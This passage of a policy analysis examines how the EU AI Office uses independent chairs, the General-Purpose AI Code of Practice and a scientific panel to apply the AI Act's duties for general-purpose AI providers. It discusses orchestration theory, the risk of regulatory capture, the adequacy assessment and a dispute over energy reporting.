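# How the EU AI Office steers developers of general-purpose AI: the Code of Practice and the scientific panel

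## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the use of intermediaries

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages over the following three years (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and places heavy obligations on others, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into many products.

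That chapter is short and sets broad duties, leaving the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Thirteen outside experts wrote the code for the Commission, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including companies bound by the rules. The Commission published it as the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) on 10 July 2025. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the Code key to putting the AI Act into practice and mentions the heated discussions around it. It is fair to ask whether public authorities or the industry direct the rules under such an arrangement.

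### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into a variety of other systems. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping, before any release on the market. The Act already covers AI products, but it also regulates the models themselves because, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, they form the basis for a range of "downstream" systems, which other companies build on top of them. A flaw in one model can appear in all of those systems.

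The definition also refers to "significant generality" without quantifying it, but the Commission gave an indicative threshold in non-binding guidelines in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset takes about that much computation. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a July 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

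The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not it charges for the model or has an office in Europe. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The Act places extra duties on developers of a smaller group of models that pose what it calls systemic risk. This risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through everything built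 on the model.

The Act again uses training compute as the practical test, presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. That is a hundred times the figure for counting as general-purpose. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from a panel of scientists, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. It therefore has considerable influence over which companies carry the heaviest duties, however those duties are worded.

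Article 53 lists what every provider owes:

- technical documentation of the model, which the AI Office (the Commission's AI supervisor) can request;
- information for the companies that build on the model, so that they understand its capabilities and limits;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- a public summary of the content used for training.

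Providers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation and the information for downstream companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and provide an "adequate" level of security for the model and its physical infrastructure.

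Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify in enough detail which risks a company should test for, how hard it should try to find them, or at what point a model is too dangerous to release. The Act gives no figures for any of this, so whoever supplies the answers decides much of what compliance requires in practice.

### The bodies involved

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It is not an independent agency, and under the Act any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. In a consultation paper on its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) described itself as "exclusively responsible" for supervising and enforcing the providers' duties. National governments are represented on the AI Board, which has one representative per member state, advises on the Act and took part in assessing the Code.

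The chairs, including vice-chairs, are the 13 independent experts the AI Office appointed to write the Code. Over 1,000 people and organisations gave them input, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025); a later Commission question-and-answer page puts the number at over 1,400. The scientific panel is a separate body of 60 independent experts. It has advised the AI Office and national authorities since June 2026, and it can send the AI Office the formal warning mentioned above, which the Act calls a qualified alert.

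The rules target providers of general-purpose AI, and providers also took part in the consultations that shaped the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI among the Code's signatories.

The main dates run as follows:

- August 2024: The AI Act enters into force. Work on the Code had started the month before.
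- February 2025: The Act's first bans take effect, on eight uses of AI.
- 2 May 2025: The Act's deadline for the Code passes without a finished text.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code.
- 18 July 2025: The Commission follows with the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).
- 2 August 2025: The duties in Articles 53 and 55 start to apply, though the Commission cannot yet enforce them.
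- 1 June 2026: The Commission appoints the scientific panel.
- 8 July 2026: EU lawmakers amend the Act through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers begin.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
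- December 2026: A ninth ban takes effect, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out.

Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

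### Why the Act left the duties general

The Commission's proposal followed EU product-safety law, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets set requirements before selling it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers added the separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations.

EU product law usually sets broad requirements and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. These standards did not yet exist for AI. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) dates the start of the standard-setting work to May 2023 and gives a projected finish of 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The Code fills the gap because Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code of practice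 to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

Lawmakers may also have left out the detail on purpose. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), a paper on human-computer interaction from the last months of the legislative process, describes the Act's wording as deliberately abstract. It says lawmakers wanted rules that would stay flexible, apply broadly and leave no loopholes, with codes of practice to make them specific. The paper is about the Act as a whole and offers little evidence of what the negotiators intended. Still, the two explanations are compatible. Lawmakers were in a hurry and the technology changed while they negotiated, so they had both good and bad reasons to put off the detail.

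### Orchestration

In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, the political scientists Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) observe that most governing is indirect, meaning that a government brings in a third party to influence the people or companies it wants to reach. They distinguish two ways of doing this.

Delegation works like a contract. A government grants a body authority to act on its behalf, pays it, monitors it, and can take the authority back. From the 1980s, many cities delegated the running of their water supply to private firms. Many firms skimped on maintenance, and many cities took the service back in the 1990s and 2000s.

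Orchestration is looser. The governing body cannot command the third party, so it looks for one that already shares its goals and enlists its voluntary help. It then offers support, which may be material, such as money, or what the article calls "ideational", meaning guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. By attaching conditions to this support, the orchestrator can nudge the intermediary in the direction it wants. It can do little more, because an intermediary that loses interest can leave, or stay and make only a token effort.

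A government that delegates picks agents for their ability and risks that they won't do as they are told, while an orchestrator picks intermediaries for their goals and may find that they lack the ability to do the job. Success can also cause problems. After the EU created its single market in 1992, member states helped their banks grow into national champions. The banks then depended less on their home markets, and many later lobbied to move banking oversight to the European level, away from the governments that had helped them.

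A regulator often accepts so little control because it has no better option. *International organizations as orchestrators* (2015), a book edited by the same four scholars, describes bodies that steer others to get around their own limited authority and resources. A regulator may also need outside expertise, and tight control can defeat that purpose because an expert whom the government can overrule at will adds little credibility. Outsiders can also lend a policy legitimacy, or reach companies that officials cannot. The article adds some less flattering motives: orchestration attracts less attention from politicians who might block a formal grant of power, and it makes blame easier to avoid.

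The AI Office plainly fits the part about expertise. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026, days before the enforcement powers began. That is not many for examining the products of the world's largest technology companies, although a headcount doesn't measure how good the people are, and this one dates from two years after work on the Code started.

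Abbott and colleagues point out that volunteers rarely take on tasks that would seriously harm their own interests. This limit of orchestration matters particularly when the intermediary and the target are close. In early modern Europe, states relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes, but this system was weak at taxing the notables themselves. A regulator that asks AI companies to look for reasons to hold back their own products should expect a similar difficulty.

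### Intermediaries and capture

Two of those scholars later generalised the idea with David Levi-Faur. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship among a regulator, an intermediary and a target. The regulator makes rules for the target, and the intermediary helps to interpret the rules, put them into practice or monitor compliance. The model covers both hard contracts and soft persuasion. In the EU case, the Commission is the regulator, the providers are the targets, and the chairs and the scientific panel are the intermediaries.

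The article lists four things an intermediary can bring: capacity to do the work, expertise, independence and legitimacy. It also hypothesizes that regulators will use intermediaries more where the rules are broad or ambiguous, because somebody has to interpret them. This fits the AI Act fairly well. When the rules are very broad, an intermediary that interprets them ends up making rules, and the article calls such an intermediary a secondary regulator.

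Capture here means the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. In its classic form, a company or industry comes to dominate the regulator directly. Capture can also happen through an intermediary. The industry may influence the intermediary, which then recommends softer rules to the regulator, or an intermediary friendly to the industry may interpret existing rules generously or monitor compliance laxly. The standard example is the financial crisis of 2008. Regulators had relied on private credit rating agencies to judge how risky banks' investments were, and critics widely saw the agencies as having favoured private interests and failed.

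This is easier when the target pays the intermediary or can choose among several, because either gives the target leverage. An intermediary that understands the subject far better than the regulator may also end up leading the regulator, and its interests may differ from the public's. In a companion paper, *Enriching the RIT Framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) stress that much depends on how intermediaries are selected and who selects them.

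But intermediaries can also protect against capture. An independent body that cares about the purpose of the rules can expose a weak regulator, and it is harder for an industry to win over two bodies that watch each other than a single office. The opposite danger is that the regulator dominates the intermediary and uses it to create an illusion of action.

All this makes capture difficult to prove. If a company objects to a draft rule and the drafters change it in response, the company had influence. But if the old rule was unworkable and the new one protects the public equally well at lower cost, the consultation worked as intended. Calling the change capture requires some evidence that the public lost protection and the industry gained by it. Counting the changes that companies requested and got is only a first step toward showing this.

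### Where the AI Office departs from the theory

A pure orchestrator has only soft influence, but the Commission has much more. The Code is voluntary, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider within their scope, including those that refuse to sign. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

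The Commission also has some hard control over the intermediary. Its AI Office appointed the chairs, and Article 56 let the Commission write binding rules if it found their text inadequate. That looks closer to delegation. Abbott and colleagues treat the two methods as ends of a continuum and give examples of governments that combine them. A government may set up a central bank by law and then rely on persuasion to influence it. British colonial rule in Sierra Leone began with inducements to local rulers and ended with force against those who refused.

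The EU's rules also move from soft to hard enforcement, but on a timetable everyone knew in advance. While the chairs were drafting the Code, the AI Office could not yet penalise any provider under these rules. The European Commission also promised that, for the first year after the duties took effect, it would treat signatories that fell short of their commitments as acting in good faith. Because the law set the enforcement date from the start, companies negotiating the Code knew that a text they disliked might later guide a regulator that could penalise them. This gave them reason both to cooperate and to lobby.

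It is harder to say whether the hard powers make the AI Office less dependent on others. Abbott and colleagues observe that delegation fails when the principal cannot monitor its agent, and enforcement likewise fails when the enforcer cannot monitor the company. An office that has to trust a company's own tests does not gain much from the right to withdraw a model, because it still needs someone who can tell it when to use that right.

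Four questions separate the kinds of control that are at stake:

1. Who sets the goals? Parliament and the member states did so in the Act, but in terms so broad that a list of which systemic risks to examine is partly a choice of goals.
2. Who writes the text? The chairs held the pen, and the companies, the other participants and the AI Office all had ways of reaching them.
3. Who can reject it? The Commission could have found the Code inadequate, and a provider can decline to sign. The two refusals have very different consequences.
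4. Who checks conduct? A rule that a company both interprets and tests for itself is a different thing from one that an outsider can verify, even if the wording is the same.

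## What the AI Act delegates and what the Commission keeps

The first paragraph of Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes of practice, taking international approaches into account. The article does not oblige any provider, expert or trade association to draft one. Under the first paragraph, the AI Office can therefore ask for a text but cannot order one, which is nearly pure orchestration. The later paragraphs give the Commission considerably more power.

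### Article 56 step by step

The AI Office and the AI Board must "aim to ensure" that a code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The text of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full, lists four subjects that this includes:

- how providers keep their documentation up to date;
- how detailed the public summary of training content should be;
- which systemic risks exist at EU level, and where they come from;
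- how providers should assess and manage those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability.

The words "at least" led to a dispute over what the Code should include. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025), written midway through the drafting, reports that industry wanted nothing beyond the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups wanted stronger measures, such as mandatory external assessments.

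Under paragraph 3, the AI Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities, to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society, industry, academia, companies that build on the models and independent experts "may support the process". Read literally, this gives providers a more direct role than independent experts, though neither group has a right to take part.

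A code should set out clear objectives and contain commitments or measures to achieve them, with performance indicators where appropriate. It should take account of everyone's interests, including those of the people the models affect. The AI Office should also aim to have participants report to it regularly on what they have done, with allowances for smaller companies.

Once a code has been drafted, public bodies assess whether it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 (the adequacy assessment) and publish the result. The AI Office may invite providers to adhere to the code, and a provider without a systemic-risk model can limit itself to the commitments under Article 53. The AI Office must later encourage reviews of the code, particularly as standards emerge. If no code could be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write binding common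 rules itself.

### Independent chairs were a choice

The AI Office devised the chairs, the plenary and the separate workshops for providers, none of which Article 56 mentions. This roughly reversed the roles in paragraph 3, since independent experts wrote the Code and the providers commented on drafts. The AI Office could just as lawfully have let the companies write the Code and assessed the result afterwards. Kutterer and Karathanasis described the framework as "industry-driven yet enforceable", which fits the text of the article better than it fits the process the AI Office set up.

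This choice weakened the providers' control over the text, but the law does not require the AI Office to repeat it. The Office could let a group of signatories draft the next revision without breaching Article 56. The chairs also had no legal standing of their own, and the Act gave them no right to have their text accepted and no protection from the AI Office, which had appointed them.

### What a provider gains by following the Code

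A code has a weaker legal effect than the harmonised standard it stands in for. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only a standard gives the provider a "presumption of conformity" with the duties it covers. If the Commission suspects that a company has tested a model too little, but the company followed a standard on testing, the Commission must first rebut the presumption that this was enough. A company that followed the Code instead has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that the Act requires more, without having to rebut a presumption.

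Article 53(4) attaches the presumption of conformity only to standards, although Kutterer and Karathanasis wrote that signatories could also rely on adherence to an adequate code for that presumption. Lawmakers confirmed the narrower reading in the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Recital 41, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and excludes a presumption of conformity. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but this one agrees with the articles.

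A provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, but the Act does not define which means would be adequate. The provider therefore has to propose its own criteria and show that it meets them, and the Commission may reject those criteria.

When the Commission fines a provider for a breach, it takes into account the commitments the provider made under a code. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and Kutterer and Karathanasis suggest that signatories could receive lower ones. They also point to the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, under which a company may be misleading consumers if it advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it.

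The Code may have to stand in for a technical standard for a long time because, as Kutterer and Karathanasis point out, the Commission's May 2023 request for AI standards did not include general-purpose models. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), however, describes the Code as a help to companies while external bodies develop the technical standards. Even if a standard arrives, recital 117 of the Act foresees that the AI Office will assess whether it is suitable, so the Commission keeps some control over that step as well.

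Relying on standards would not obviously give public bodies more control over the rules. CEN and CENELEC, which write the standards, are private associations in which industry experts do much of the drafting. Their work on AI has already drawn the attention of the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

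### Earlier EU codes

The EU had used voluntary codes for technology companies before, mostly for online platforms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, also provide for such codes.

| Code | Who writes it | What backs it | If a company leaves or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 2016 | The Commission with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube | National laws against hate speech, but no EU penalty for breaking the code | No formal consequence |
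| Disinformation, 2018 | Online platforms and advertising bodies | The prospect of legislation | No formal consequence |
| Disinformation, 2022 | The signatories, following Commission guidance | The Digital Services Act, once it applied | The company loses a way to show its efforts, but the Act still binds it |
| Codes under the GDPR | Trade associations, with approval by data protection authorities | The GDPR's fines and an accredited monitoring body | The GDPR still applies; the monitoring body can itself expel a company that breaks the code |
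| Codes under the Digital Services Act | Companies and other groups, at the Commission's encouragement | The Act's fines and yearly audits of the largest platforms | An unexplained refusal can count against the company in an investigation |
| General-purpose AI, 2025 | 13 independent chairs | Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act | The provider must show alternative adequate means |

Kutterer and Karathanasis describe how EU policymakers gradually came to accept codes. Policymakers at first resisted them as too weak for European regulatory traditions, and critics of the 2018 disinformation code complained that it had no enforcement mechanism. The 2022 version was stronger, and the Digital Services Act then made codes a regular part of platform law.

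In the best-known departure, Twitter left the 2022 disinformation code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied publicly that its obligations remained. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms that August, and in December the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, by then called X, partly over its measures against information manipulation. Leaving the code was not itself an offence. X stayed in the separate hate speech code, signing the revised version in January 2025.

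A company could leave a code with little consequence when no law backed it. Once there was a law, a company that left still had the legal duties but lost a convenient way to show compliance. The AI Code has had a law behind it from the start. It also differs from the others in the table because outsiders wrote it, while the companies that were going to sign the other codes wrote the commitments themselves or took a direct part in writing them.

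Kutterer and Karathanasis consider the GDPR's codes the closest precedent, because they also help companies demonstrate compliance with a binding law. But independent national authorities enforce the GDPR, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. A company that disagrees with the Commission's view of the Code can go to court, but it has no other regulator to turn to.

### The adequacy assessment

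The 2024 version of Article 56(6) made the AI Office and the AI Board jointly responsible for assessing whether the Code was adequate. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Board reached the same conclusion in its own assessment.

The opinion came three weeks after the Commission had published the Code and one day before the duties began to apply. If the Code had been rejected then, the Commission could have replaced it with common rules, but only after drafting them and submitting them to a vote by a committee of national representatives. In the meantime, providers would have had binding duties and no agreed way of showing that they met them. The power to reject the Code was therefore much weaker in those final weeks than it was in law.

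The Commission's power to write its own rules if the Code turned out badly may have been more useful earlier, during the drafting, when everyone involved knew about it. Kutterer and Karathanasis point out that the Commission was not obliged to use this power, and they consider that discretion a significant source of influence. A company that wanted the Code to fail could not be sure whether stricter rules would follow or none at all.

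### The dispute over general validity

The 2024 Act also let the Commission give a code "general validity within the Union" by approving it through an implementing act, a binding Commission measure on which national representatives vote. The Act did not define "general validity", and Kutterer and Karathanasis described two ways to read it.

On the broad reading, general validity would have made the Code binding on every provider, including those that refused to sign. This is similar to German labour law, where the state can extend a collective agreement to a whole sector so that companies outside it do not undercut those inside. Otherwise, a provider might stay out of the Code because it expects the AI Office to check the signatories first. The broad reading also fits with the common rules, which would replace a failed code and apply to all providers. It would be odd if a successful code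 reached fewer companies than those rules.

On the narrow reading, which comes from the GDPR, general validity means only that a code counts in every member state. That is useful in data protection, where each country has its own authority, but it would add little for general-purpose models, which have a single supervisor. Kutterer and Karathanasis therefore found the narrow reading hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act, though they thought both readings defensible. The broad reading also has a serious problem, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) expressly allow alternative adequate means of compliance, and a code that bound everyone would leave little of that option.

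By March 2025 the Commission had not chosen between the readings, so providers had to negotiate over a voluntary code without knowing whether it would stay voluntary. They also had no precedent, because the Commission had never used the equivalent power under the GDPR.

Lawmakers ended the dispute in July 2026 by deleting the power. The new Article 56(6), which the European Parliament and Council adopted in the Digital Omnibus, no longer contains the sentence on general validity. Whatever the old wording meant, the Commission can no longer extend the Code to companies that refuse it. According to Recital 41, the Commission should have such powers only where they are strictly necessary, and a code with limited legal effect does not need an implementing act. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

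The same amendment made the Commission alone responsible for assessing a code. The AI Board, previously a joint assessor, is now an adviser, but the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion and would need good reasons to overrule it. National governments lost some influence over the assessment, and they also lost the vote that came with the implementing act. The law, presented as simplification, therefore took one power away from the Commission but strengthened its role in assessing codes.

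Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the only procedure for approving one has been removed. Recital 41 addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, probably by mistake for Article 55(2).

The Commission's power to write common rules remains unchanged in Article 56(9). One of its two triggers, the lack of a finished code by 2 August 2025, can no longer occur. The other is a finding that the code is inadequate. The Commission must keep monitoring whether a code achieves its objectives, so it could arguably reverse its 2025 opinion that the Code is adequate and then write common rules. But Article 56 contains no procedure for such a reversal, and a provider that had relied on the Code would have reason to challenge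 it.

### The complaint about energy reporting

A dispute over energy reporting shows how these powers work in practice. Article 53 requires providers to document their model's energy consumption. A provider that does not know the figure can base it on the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Code's documentation form also asks for energy figures but allows an exemption. A provider can claim it when it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider", according to the Green Software Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes low-carbon software.

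Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the AI Act through the legislative process, objected to this exemption. On 29 July 2025 he wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, calling the exemption a last-minute loophole that defied the legal text and asking the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission found the Code adequate three days later.

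On the Act's wording alone, Lagodinsky seems to have the better argument. The Act provides for an estimate when a provider does not know its energy use, and providers normally have something to estimate from because they must document their training compute anyway. In the companies' favour, many rent their computing power, and an estimate made without details of the hardware could be far off. That is a reason to accept rough figures, but less clearly a reason to accept no figures at all.

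The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend the text. In October 2025 Lagodinsky took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. He argued that the exemption violated binding law and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He also suggested that the Commission approve the Code by an implementing act so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. Approving the Code this way with the exemption still in it would also have given the exemption more weight.

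The Commission is right that Article 56 gives it no power to rewrite a code, but its conclusion that it may not examine the parts does not follow. It has to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and it is hard to see how it could do that without going through those obligations. The Commission could have named the energy exemption as a gap while accepting the rest, or asked for a correction, since Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes.

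Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's announcement, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, says she asked the Commission to address the energy concerns themselves, clarify its position that it could not assess individual elements of the Code, and explain how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity. Anjinho asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

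The Digital Omnibus made the last of these questions moot in July by removing the power. Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. As the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) indicates, she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on energy data. Her encouragement does not bind the Commission, and she cannot strike down a clause of the Code. A signatory that uses the exemption still runs some legal risk, because the Code gives no presumption of conformity and cannot override the Act. But the Commission would find it hard to penalise a company for following a text that the Commission itself had declared adequate.

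Energy use was already difficult to measure when the Act was being negotiated. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, said in November 2024 that it had been "hardly possible to measure" (Euronews, 2024). The Commission has since consulted on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI, as part of a study that may also lead to an energy label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. If the study produces a workable method, the Commission can introduce it without the Code. Article 53(5) already allows the Commission to set binding methods for measuring and calculating what providers must document, including energy consumption, and these would apply to providers whether or not they have signed the Code.

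## How the Code was drafted

The AI Office seems to have first planned a much narrower process. In July 2024, a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote a letter objecting to the Commission's plan to "initially involve only interested providers" of general-purpose models. The group included Brando Benifei, who had helped draft the AI Act. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they warned that companies that already dominated the market could define the practices "on their own terms". They wanted civil society, academics and other businesses to be involved too.

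On 30 July, less than three weeks after that report, the AI Office invited all of these groups to take part. Its *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* gives inclusiveness and transparency as the reasons for the invitation and does not mention an earlier plan, so only the timing suggests that the letter had an effect.

Experience with the disinformation code probably mattered too. After the weak 2018 version, the Commission brought civil society into the revision and pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Kai Zenner, who had worked on the AI Act negotiations for an MEP, and Cornelia Kutterer, a consultant, describe this process as the AI Office's blueprint in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*.

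The AI Office kept part of its first idea by holding separate meetings for providers alongside the open process. Most of the later arguments about fairness concern those meetings.

### Who could take part

The AI Office put all participants into one body, the plenary, but set different entry conditions for each kind of participant. Every organisation had to be listed in the Transparency Register, the EU's list of lobbyists. Providers needed operations in the EU, or evidence of genuine steps towards them. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations had to be present in the EU already and to represent a wider group that the Code would affect. Academics could join as individuals from anywhere.

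A company that assessed itself as a provider and supplied evidence could also attend workshops with the chairs in every round and state at the closing plenary whether it expected to use the Code.

Applications closed on 25 August, which gave interested groups less than four weeks to apply, during the summer holidays. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary online on 30 September. The AI Office had also collected almost 430 responses to a public consultation, which it planned to draw on for the first draft, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

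### The chairs

Academics and other independent experts could volunteer as chairs on the same application form. The AI Office alone chose the chairs, based on their expertise, independence and ability to run a large consultation. Parliament and the member states had no formal role in the selection.

The independence rule barred chairs from having any financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. Candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interests and commit to acting in the public interest. The European AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations. It did not pay the chairs, though it expected them to work weekly, with some intensive periods between September 2024 and April 2025.

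It appointed 13 people to lead four working groups:

| Working group | Subject | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
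| 4 | Providers' internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was the best known. Schaake had been an MEP for ten years, and Peukert is a professor of copyright law in Frankfurt. Several of the others had worked on AI safety for governments. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, Zacherl helped build its technical team, and Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Zacherl had also worked at DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. The rule did not bar people who had worked for a provider, and it would have been hard to find enough experts if it had.

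Criticism of the selection of chairs began before the AI Office had announced any names. Six days before the opening plenary, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that three MEPs were questioning how the Commission was making the appointments. According to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*, they were concerned about the timing and the chairs' international expertise. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja Hahn* shows that Hahn, a German MEP, submitted a formal question about the appointments in December 2024, after the first draft had come out.

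MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a law journal article, later objected that some chairs were neither EU citizens nor affiliated with EU institutions. The Commission's biographies list ten of the 13 with an EU country, but only four had their main post at an institution in the EU. The rest mostly worked at universities in the United States, Canada and Britain. Zenner and Kutterer had argued beforehand that including chairs from outside the EU would be an advantage, because many of the leading experts work there and non-EU companies would more readily accept a text that such people had helped to write. That seems a fair trade-off for a code aimed mainly at American companies, although it doesn't address the complaint that the chairs answered to no European electorate.

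In its call, the AI Office said the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" what others submitted, but the chairs also had to choose between incompatible comments. The AI Office had asked participants to look for common ground and had not provided for a vote. Zenner and Kutterer called the chairs the "de facto pen holders".

Working Group 2 started its list of systemic risks from a proposal by the AI Office, which also worked with the chairs to keep the four parts consistent. The Commission therefore had a say in the text well before the adequacy assessment, including on systemic risk, one of the subjects the Act leaves most open.

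### A drafting round

The AI Office planned for each round to begin with a draft from the chairs. The working groups would then meet online to discuss it, participants would have about two weeks to comment in writing, and the providers would meet the chairs separately. The chairs would then revise the draft.

The first draft was based mainly on the public consultation and a workshop with providers on 23 October 2024, according to *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, a copy of the Commission's notice on theinternetofthings.eu. The providers had therefore spoken to the chairs before there was a draft, while everyone else had only written to them.

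The chairs' first draft came out on Thursday 14 November. The working groups met from Monday to Thursday of the following week, and the plenary met on the Friday. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs asked for written comments by noon on 28 November. They received 354 responses, and the next draft came out exactly three weeks after the deadline. That left 13 unpaid people with other jobs very little time to read the responses, settle the disagreements and rewrite a legal text. In the second draft, also published by the Commission, the chairs said that in the short time available they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details.

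| Text | Published | Written comments due | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Working groups 18–21 November; plenary 22 November |
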